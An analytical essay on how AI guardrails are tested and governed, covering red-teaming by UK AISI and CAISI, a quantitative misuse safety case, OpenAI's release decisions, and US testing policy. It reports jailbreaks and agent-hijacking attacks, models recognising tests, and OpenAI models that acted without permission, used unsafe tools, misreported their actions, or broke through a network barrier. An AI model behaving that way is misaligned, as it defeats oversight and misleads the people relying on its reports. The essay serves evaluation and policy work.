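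Press coverage adds little independent confirmation. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* (2025) relies mainly on the posts, but it reports that OpenAI's engineers first thought the ChatGPT Agent flaws were useless, whereas OpenAI attributes that view to CAISI. It also mentions access to training data, which neither post does. Md Raz, a New York University doctoral student quoted in the article, says commercial models are getting harder to jailbreak, but his impression of GPT-4 and GPT-5 can't show how much the government testers contributed.

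The companies had a reason to present the work as a success, and the institutes depend on them for access. The reported failures are still easier to believe than the general claims of improvement, because a company that wanted only good publicity would be unlikely to invent a flaw that let attackers take over its product half the time. The companies give almost no numbers to support the claims of improvement.

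### UK AISI's five steps

A list of repaired flaws doesn't settle whether a system is safe enough to release. In February 2025, UK AISI proposed a five-step process for deciding this about misuse guardrails. It set out the details in *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* (2025) and published a template of questions for developers to answer. For the utility's vendor, the steps would look like this:

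1. State the requirement. "Users may not use the assistant for sabotage" is a rule for users. The vendor has to turn it into a requirement for the guardrails, such as "the guardrails must prevent an outsider who can send reports from causing a switching operation". It should also name the attackers it has in mind and any assumptions it makes.
2. List the planned guardrails. UK AISI distinguishes system safeguards, which stop a person who is using the system from getting harmful results; access safeguards, which keep that person out altogether; and maintenance safeguards, which keep the other two working. The vendor's filter, its login checks and its process for repairing new flaws are examples.
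3. Gather evidence that the guardrails are sufficient, for instance from red-teaming. Outsiders should collect some of the evidence or assess what the vendor has collected.
4. Plan regular reassessment, because people will find new jailbreaks after release.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim that the guardrails meet the requirement and will go on meeting it. UK AISI wants developers to show this justification to outside reviewers and, where possible, to publish a version with sensitive details removed.

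Writing the requirement before running the tests helps prevent a vendor from choosing a requirement to fit its filter's results.

But the process includes no pass mark. Two reviewers could follow all five steps, agree that a jailbreak takes 30 hours to find, and disagree about whether 30 hours is enough. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* (2025) addresses which measurements, with which thresholds, should determine a release decision.

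### An example safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In May 2025, Clymer and colleagues published a safety case for a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant could, without guardrails, help people cause large-scale harm. The developer has to show that the assistant with guardrails doesn't raise the expected harm above a threshold, T.

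The case concerns novices, defined as people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. An "attempt" means that a novice works on a harmful project for more than two weeks. The yearly risk is:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year and D the expected damage if one succeeds. The function p(t) gives the chance of success for someone who spends time t, and f(t) describes how long different people are willing to spend. The integral is simply the average chance of success across all attempts. The developer calculates R with no assistant and again with the guarded assistant, and the difference is the harm that the assistant adds. (The published formula for the risk with no assistant uses the success rate for the unguarded one. This must be a misprint, because the guarded assistant could then never appear to add any risk.)

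The red-team results enter through p(t). Clymer and colleagues assume that guardrails don't change what a novice eventually achieves, only how long it takes:

p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

A novice who needs r answers and can use Q of them per week would take r/Q weeks with an unguarded assistant. The guardrails add E(r), the time needed to evade them r times. The developer estimates E(r) from the red team's performance.

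In a hypothetical example, the guardrails double the time every project takes, and nobody succeeds within two weeks even with an unguarded assistant.

| Time a person will spend | Share of attempts | Success with no assistant | Success with unguarded assistant | Success with guarded assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 70% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 8 weeks | 20% | 0.5% | 4% | 1% |
| 16 weeks | 10% | 2% | 10% | 4% |
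| Average over all attempts | | 0.3% | 2.5% | 0.6% |

With 20 attempts a year, the unguarded assistant would add 0.44 successful attacks a year and the guarded one 0.06. If the threshold is 0.1, the developer may release the guarded assistant but not the unguarded one.

#### After release

The developer in the example keeps updating the calculation after release, because far more people will then be looking for jailbreaks. Its red team keeps working throughout, with permission to search the internet and buy jailbreaks on black markets, as a real attacker might. The developer feeds new results into the risk model, and if the model forecasts that the risk will pass the threshold, the developer has one month to improve the guardrails or restrict access.

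To check that a month is short enough, Clymer and colleagues simulate a sudden universal jailbreak that defeats every guardrail. Harmful projects take a long time, so in their example the risk doesn't pass the threshold until three months later.

The developer also adds known jailbreaks to the training data every 24 hours. A red-teamer with one good jailbreak could finish the list of harmful requests in an afternoon, before the next update, while a real novice could use only a few answers a day. During the test, the developer therefore updates the guardrails after every three successful requests, or after 24 hours if that comes sooner. It doesn't otherwise train on the red team's attacks, so that the guardrails don't become good at stopping only this red team.

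### Where the argument is weakest

The most important numbers come from outside the testbed. In the example above, the guarded assistant passes with 20 attempts a year. With 40, it would add 0.12 successful attacks and fail, even though the guardrails and the red team's results would be the same. Nobody can count secret attempts to cause large-scale harm, so the developer has to ask experts for an estimate. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters", but argue that an uncertain model is generally better than none. They suggest cautious estimates, but warn that too much caution amounts to "crying wolf" and needlessly burdens companies.

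That seems a fair reason to use the model to find out which assumptions matter, but it is a much weaker reason to approve a release based on the result when a believable change in one guess would reverse the decision.

The model also simplifies how attackers behave. It fixes the number of attempts per year, and the simulation assumes that a new jailbreak doesn't change how many people try or when. But a widely publicised jailbreak might attract people who would never have looked for one. The paper concedes that some of its assumptions are false but says developers can make all of them conservative, for example by assuming more attempts from the start. This works only if someone can estimate how many extra attempts a jailbreak would prompt.

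Another premise is that the tested requests represent the ways a novice could cause harm. If a threat has many routes, no list will cover them all. Clymer and colleagues propose testing requests that are especially easy to get past the guardrails, perhaps because they closely resemble harmless ones. If red-teamers can't get those answered, they probably can't get the harder ones answered either.

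The month allowed for repairs is a more serious limit for the utility because it depends on harm taking weeks of work and many requests. A hijacked assistant can open a breaker in a second, and the paper leaves such fast threats as an open question. A safety case for the control-room assistant would have to rely on guardrails that stop the first attempt, such as an interlock, and could rely little on quick repairs.

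The premise that has weakened most is that the model behaves in the test as it will in use. In May 2025, Clymer and colleagues supported it partly on the grounds that models didn't appear able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. OpenAI has since reported that each generation of its models is better at recognising tests. The paper's other reason still has some force, since it is hard to see why a model would secretly want to help novices do harm. But even without a secret goal, a model may refuse more often when it recognises a test. The red team will then need more hours to get past the guardrails, which will look stronger than they are. Developers should now support this premise with their own measurements.

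### How OpenAI decides what to release

Among the cases here, no company has published a release decision based on a full calculation of this kind. OpenAI's decisions in the autumn of 2026 show most clearly how test results affect a release in practice.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides a model's life into three stages, with a safety review before the model moves to the next. During research, the company keeps the model in a sealed environment. During internal deployment, when employees use the model for their own work, the company tests whether it does what people intend (its alignment) and monitors it closely. At external deployment, the company adds protections against misuse and misbehaviour on a large scale.

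The middle stage matters because risk rises before any customer has access. ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the same account, explains that employees can connect a model to the wider internet and to the company's Slack, code and internal systems. A review held only before public release would come too late for those risks.

OpenAI now wants safety cases even earlier. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can soon be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. ITHome reports that the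 company accepts that this will slow releases.

People still make the final decision. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which guardrails a model needs, company leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. The framework requires guardrails before release for models with "High" capability in a dangerous field, and also during development for models with "Critical" capability.

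#### The model OpenAI held back

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report of 28 September, says that in internal tests the model sometimes went ahead without asking for permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

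The same model had improved in another respect by becoming less likely to give up on hard tasks. Jain described a tension between persistence and staying within authorised limits. The utility would face the same tension, because an assistant that never gives up on clearing an alarm may do it by switching off the sensor.

OpenAI held back one model rather than the whole generation. On 26 October it published *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety documentation for GPT-6.1 Terra. *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers the next Astra, followed on 17 November.

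In a separate incident on 20 September, an OpenAI research model in training got through a flaw in the network barrier and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about another two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days, according to ITHome. The company has since built a central control that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a stop command. This control addresses the slow response but not the flaw in the barrier, and it does not shorten any delay before a person or program gives the command.

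#### Whose tests counted

| Decision | Main evidence | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Repair ChatGPT Agent, July 2025 | A working takeover attack | CAISI |
| Strengthen biological-misuse guardrails, May to August 2025 | Universal jailbreaks and faulty configurations | UK AISI, alongside OpenAI's other testing |
| Rate GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, 1 September 2026 | Further capability evaluations | OpenAI |
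| Release GPT-6 Astra, from 3 September 2026 | A system card that includes outside tests | Mostly OpenAI, with contributions from UK AISI and Apollo Research |
| Pause training of the most capable models, September 2026 | An alert from monitoring during a real incident | OpenAI |
| Withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Internal safety tests | OpenAI |

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) attributes the Critical rating to evidence the company gathered and evaluations it ran. Under OpenAI's own rules, that rating required stronger guardrails.

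UK AISI found unrequested supply-chain attacks when testing GPT-6 Astra, which customers already had, so the finding is not evidence that the institute stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. The two could easily be linked because the institute published its finding on the same day as the Wall Street Journal's report, and Mint covered both in one article.

OpenAI probably knew of that finding when it released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on UK AISI's alignment tests, and Futurum Group's analysis of the launch, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* (2026), already mentions supply-chain attacks. The release doesn't mean that OpenAI ignored the result. UK AISI had switched off the classifiers for its test, so its finding was a strong reason to keep them on in the released product.

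## Who runs the testbeds, and who sees the results

OpenAI relied mostly on its own evidence when it decided which models to release. Government testers could contribute only because the company gave them access. American agencies also rely on developers for access to other unreleased models, and the terms of that access affect what the agencies can test and what anyone else can learn from the tests.

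### The May 2026 agreements

On 5 May 2026, CAISI, the NIST testing centre that later became CAISSI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements allow the government to evaluate the companies' models before and after release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The centre had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described those agreements as "ongoing". Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* concluded that every major American developer was now taking part, but its count of five leaves out Meta.

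By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. NIST doesn't say how many of the evaluations tested guardrails. Developers frequently give the centre versions with reduced or removed safeguards so it can examine dangerous capabilities thoroughly. Testing such a version shows how much help an attacker could get after defeating the guardrails, but not how hard the guardrails are to defeat. If the utility's vendor says the government has evaluated its model, the utility should ask whether the guardrails were on.

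The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, with evaluators from other agencies, so people with security clearances can score a company's filter.

NIST's announcement mentions sharing information and "voluntary product improvements", but no duty to fix or publish what the testers find. The centre's earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic didn't provide for public transparency about the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

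### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), four weeks later, on 2 June. Section 3 describes a review that works roughly as follows:

1. Agencies including the National Security Agency (NSA) develop a classified set of benchmarks for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. They also set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
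2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building meets that threshold. The NSA's director decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser, the director of CISA and others.
3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

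Developers take part voluntarily, and the order states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that one draft of the order allowed 90 days of access, and that an early, unsigned draft would have made the review mandatory.

The benchmarks measure what a model can do, and the order doesn't require anyone to test whether the model's guardrails work. Suppose two models are equally good at breaking into computers, but one refuses nearly every malicious request and the other refuses none. Both would cross the threshold, and the officials could follow the order fully without learning which one refuses malicious requests.

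Officials have good reason to start with capability when choosing which models to examine. Guardrails can fail, so a highly capable model deserves scrutiny however well its developer has protected it. Once officials have chosen a model, though, its guardrails largely determine what an ordinary attacker can do with it.

The agencies are free to test guardrails during the 30 days, but they would have little time to get weaknesses fixed. In 2025, UK AISI and OpenAI spent months on rounds of attack and repair, meeting about once a week, a pace that would allow about four meetings in a 30-day review.

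The omission could affect our utility. Another section of the order directs officials to help local utilities, rural hospitals and community banks get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The utility might therefore receive a model that the NSA had singled out for its cyber capabilities but whose guardrails no official had tested.

The Congressional Research Service points to other gaps. A major developer might decline to take part, the criteria for covered models might be too narrow, and 30 days might be too short to find the risks. The order also relies on money Congress has already appropriated, so it is unclear who will pay for the new work.

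### The unpublished framework

The order left the details to a voluntary framework, which the administration finished by its 1 August deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Only participating companies would get the details, according to *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026).

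*Scoop* (Axios, 2026) describes parts of the framework, based on accounts from people briefed on White House meetings. They said it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. Officials from several offices would take part in the review, during which the government would keep the model in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it. At the meetings, officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to public release. Testing would then be more likely to cover the guardrails that customers will get, but there would be even less time to repair them.

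Excluding open models is hard to justify on safety grounds, because a finding can improve every copy of such a model only if it comes before release. After release, the government can still examine an open model without asking anyone, and NIST has looked for companies to host such models for its tests. But the government can then only warn people about the weaknesses it finds.

In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. They argued that secrecy entrenches the biggest developers, because smaller and open-source companies had mostly been left out of the preview (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objected that the public would learn neither the criteria nor the reasoning behind any result. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September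 (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

Keeping the benchmarks secret is sensible because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to do badly on them and stay below the threshold. But the order classifies only the benchmarking process and doesn't require the White House to keep the rest of the framework private. An attacker would gain very little from reading how a company appeals a designation or what qualifies someone as a trusted partner.

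### The American centre in late 2026

After Trump signed the order, administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies put the order into effect, according to unnamed sources in the Wall Street Journal, cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. In August, members of Congress began asking about the halt. On 8 November, the Associated Press reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research, in an article ABC News carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). NIST has continued to publish general guidance, including the October practices on containing agents, but a utility can't learn from it how a particular product performed.

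The centre also still had no permanent head in November. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, lasted four days as director in the spring. White House officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited by Tom's Hardware, although he had given up his equity in the company to take the job. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head.

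The American centre's budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, which implies roughly $80 million for UK AISI. The 2024 Senate bill on the Energy Department would have authorised 240 times the centre's budget each year for that department's AI work. The comparison with Britain probably overstates the difference in testing capacity, because the American centre can borrow evaluators from other agencies, although they have other jobs, and the national laboratories have their own staff and computers.

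In October, the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to a report by The Information summarised in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). They would report to Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, then the National Cyber Director. A White House official said the reason was coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November, the Associated Press described a looser arrangement. Two former officials, speaking anonymously to protect current staff, told it that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

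Critics fear that political appointees could alter or tone down the centre's findings in deference to the tech industry. This fear is not evidence that anyone has changed a result. Supporters argue that a closer connection to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

Cairncross has since left the post. MeriTalk's *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation* reports that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, took over temporarily in late November. Clayton also chairs the Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates the administration's AI policy. If the reported plan still stands, he would supervise some of the centre's senior testers. The NSA's director must also consult the National Cyber Director before designating a model, so Clayton would be involved in both testing and designation.

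As of May, the centre had no permanent basis in law, which makes it easier for an administration to reorganise. In June, the House Science Committee advanced a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would write the centre into law and authorise funding for it (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026).

### Britain and the European Union

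UK AISI also depends on developers for early access, but it publishes much more. While OpenAI was selling GPT-6 Astra, UK AISI reported how often the model attempted supply-chain attacks in a simulation. It has also reported how many hours its experts needed to break various guardrails. Buyers anywhere can therefore learn something about a named product from a body that doesn't sell it.

This openness has limits. The institute didn't name the two models whose jailbreak times differed 40-fold, so customers couldn't use the comparison to choose between them, and it left the companies to describe most of the 2025 joint testing. Anonymity may be a condition of access, because a developer has less reason to hand over an unreleased model if the testers might embarrass it by name. Anonymous results still show whether guardrails in general are improving.

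The utility's vendor could use one of the European Union's regulatory sandboxes to find out what the law requires of a control-room assistant. Someone would still have to test the inbox filter by attacking it, and a regulator that is good at interpreting the law may have nobody who can do that.

### The dispute over who should test

The best argument for government testing is that some of the necessary knowledge is secret. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, says that outside testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the bill he introduced on 10 November with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. The bill would require developers of covered models to give the NSA access before release, and information about their training,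 safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days, and possibly 30 more, to look for capabilities that could assist serious cyber-attacks or chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

Under the bill, a developer would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before deploying the model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. This exception would protect companies from a review that never finishes, but an understaffed agency could let a dangerous model through by being slow.

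Nobody outside government would check the NSA's work under either the current order or the bill as MeriTalk describes it. Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA's director both help set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no outside expert able to catch a mistake. Liu wants the Defense Department to bring in federally funded research and development centres, which work for the government under long-term agreements, as assessors. Her candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and centres run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses.

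In Liu's proposal, the research centre would assess the model, and federal officials with security clearances would still make the final decision. She compares this to FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services. The centres don't depend on money from the developers they would assess, because their agreements restrict outside work. They also have secure facilities and technical staff, which answers much of Gottheimer's objection to outside testers. Liu accepts that adding another assessor would take time and money, but thinks this is manageable because the centres already work under Defense Department contracts.

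Those contracts are also the weak point of the proposal. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so an assessor would be checking the judgement of an agency that belongs to the assessor's own sponsor. A research centre could probably catch a technical error, such as a scorer that marked harmless answers as dangerous. It would find it much harder to resist pressure from senior officials who wanted a particular result.

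Commercial auditors have the opposite weakness. They can be independent of the government, but the developer often pays them. In the voluntary accord signed at the White House in September, AI companies agreed to work with "independent auditors" to assess whether their systems behave as their designers intended, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. By November, the administration hadn't said how it would monitor whether the companies kept to the accord.

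Company testers have advantages none of these outsiders can match. They can test every version of a model, including a change made the day before release, and they have the account histories, live classifier scores and internal activations that some guardrails depend on. They can also fix the flaws they find. But OpenAI missed the flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, and nobody acted in time on the warnings from OpenAI's monitoring in the summer of 2026. A company also loses sales when it delays a product, which gives it a reason to read an ambiguous result favourably.

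Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, has described the government's expertise as a complement to the company's own testing, according to NewsGhana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*. That seems the more sensible way to divide the work, because a company can run thousands of routine tests on each version while a small government team concentrates on threats that require classified knowledge and attacks the company may have overlooked. Neither would test the utility's control room, with its own tools and inbox, so the utility would still need to arrange that test itself.

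#### What Congress may change

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027, but Trump remains president. Several bills would make some testing compulsory, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Obernolte co-wrote, would require independent audits, incident reports and continuing safety assessments. It would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Senator Mark Warner has proposed a separate process, led by NIST, for testing and verifying models. The two approaches would give the utility different kinds of evidence, because an auditor might check a company's whole safety process without attacking any of its guardrails.

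The original FRONTIER Act would also have stopped states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in areas including third-party audits (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). A single national rule would spare developers from preparing for 50 different audits, but if the national audit were weak, no state could add a stronger one. The bill's Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, has been rewriting it to override only state laws that are less strict. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), published on 1 December, reports that Obernolte had not yet agreed to the changes.

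Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security, which could then order a slowdown or shutdown. The bill excludes incidents that occur during red-teaming or other structured testing, a gap that matters for testbeds. The Hugging Face breach, which happened only a few days before the bill, began inside a test of an unreleased OpenAI model, so the bill might not have covered it.

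### Pressure, leaks and false reassurance

Political pressure is a particular danger when a government tests the products of a company it is in a dispute with. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026 after the company refused to loosen its guardrails on autonomous weapons. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, quoted in Tom's Hardware, warned that a government role in choosing trusted partners could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. Such a company might reasonably fear that testers would hold its model to a harsher standard than a rival's.

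Moving the tests to another agency wouldn't remove that fear, but fixed rules would reduce it. If the testers write down the pass mark and the procedure before they see the model, an official who wants a different result has to break a rule that other people know about. Liu suggests a similar remedy for choosing trusted partners. She wants NIST to consult the NSA and CISA, then publish criteria based on what an organisation does.

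Government testbeds can also leak. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive model details and cyber-threat data in federal systems could make those systems a target. A stolen model without guardrails would be more dangerous than the version on sale. The order calls for protection against outside attackers and insiders, and the access logs described to Axios would help investigators trace a theft but not undo it. Testers can limit what could be stolen by connecting to the model on the developer's computers instead of taking a copy, though this doesn't suit a classified test if the developer could see the questions.

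Staff shortages are easier to fix than the other problems because more money would help. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the American centre more funding and support. Until that happens, the centre has to choose between testing many models briefly and testing a few well. Testing a few well is usually better for guardrails, because a red team that spends one day on each of ten products may find only attacks that are already public, which the vendors could have found themselves.

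Even an honest and well-funded test can mislead people who hear only that a product passed. UK AISI found a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 but couldn't verify the safeguards OpenAI updated afterwards. A customer who knew only that the British government had tested GPT-5.5 might have assumed it had approved the version on sale. This is a reason to report results more carefully rather than test less, since the customer would hardly be safer if the institute had never found the jailbreak.

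### What testers can publish

Governments already publish safety test results for other products. The Associated Press gives the example of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crashes cars into walls and shares the data with the public. Unlike crash data, a published attack on a guardrail can lead to more attacks, so testers have to decide which details would let a reader repeat the attack or prepare a product for the test.

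| Information | When to publish it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran the test, who paid, and who decides what happens next | At once | It doesn't help an attacker |
| The version tested, which guardrails were on, and what the test left out | With the results | Customers need it to tell whether the result applies to them |
| Bypass, completed-harm and false refusal rates, with the number of trials | Usually after the developer has had time to make repairs | A high rate for a named product tells attackers where to look |
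| The general kind of attack | After the repair | Other developers can check for the same weakness |
| Working attacks and held-out test tasks | Not while they still work or are still in use | Attackers could copy the attacks, and vendors could train on the tasks |
| Classified benchmark questions and the answers to them | Not at all while they remain secret | They could reveal dangerous knowledge or let a developer avoid the threshold |

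NIST's 2025 study of agent hijacking shows how much a testing body can publish within these limits. Readers could tell from the attack success rates alone that testing with fixed attacks had made the agent look safer than it was.

Testers can publish useful results even from a classified test. Suppose they send 1,000 hostile questions about nuclear weapons to a guarded model, 40 answers get past the filter, and cleared experts judge that three of those would help someone build a weapon. The testers can publish all three numbers without revealing any question or answer. If the last number is too sensitive, they can instead state whether the result met a requirement they had set in advance. Readers still have to trust the experts' judgement, but they know what the experts were asked to judge.

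The delay before publication needs a limit, or a developer could keep a bad result secret by never finishing the repair. Testers could agree on a date in advance and publish the rates then, even if the flaw isn't fixed, while still withholding the working attack. Open-weight models need a different rule, because waiting leaves users without a warning and doesn't make it any safer to publish an attack on copies already in circulation.

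Instead of waiting for a public report, the utility can make the purchase conditional on seeing, in confidence, whatever test results the vendor is free to share, including the exact version tested and every unrepaired failure. If the vendor says that a government agency tested the model but can't reveal anything about the result, the utility should treat the assistant's guardrails as untested.
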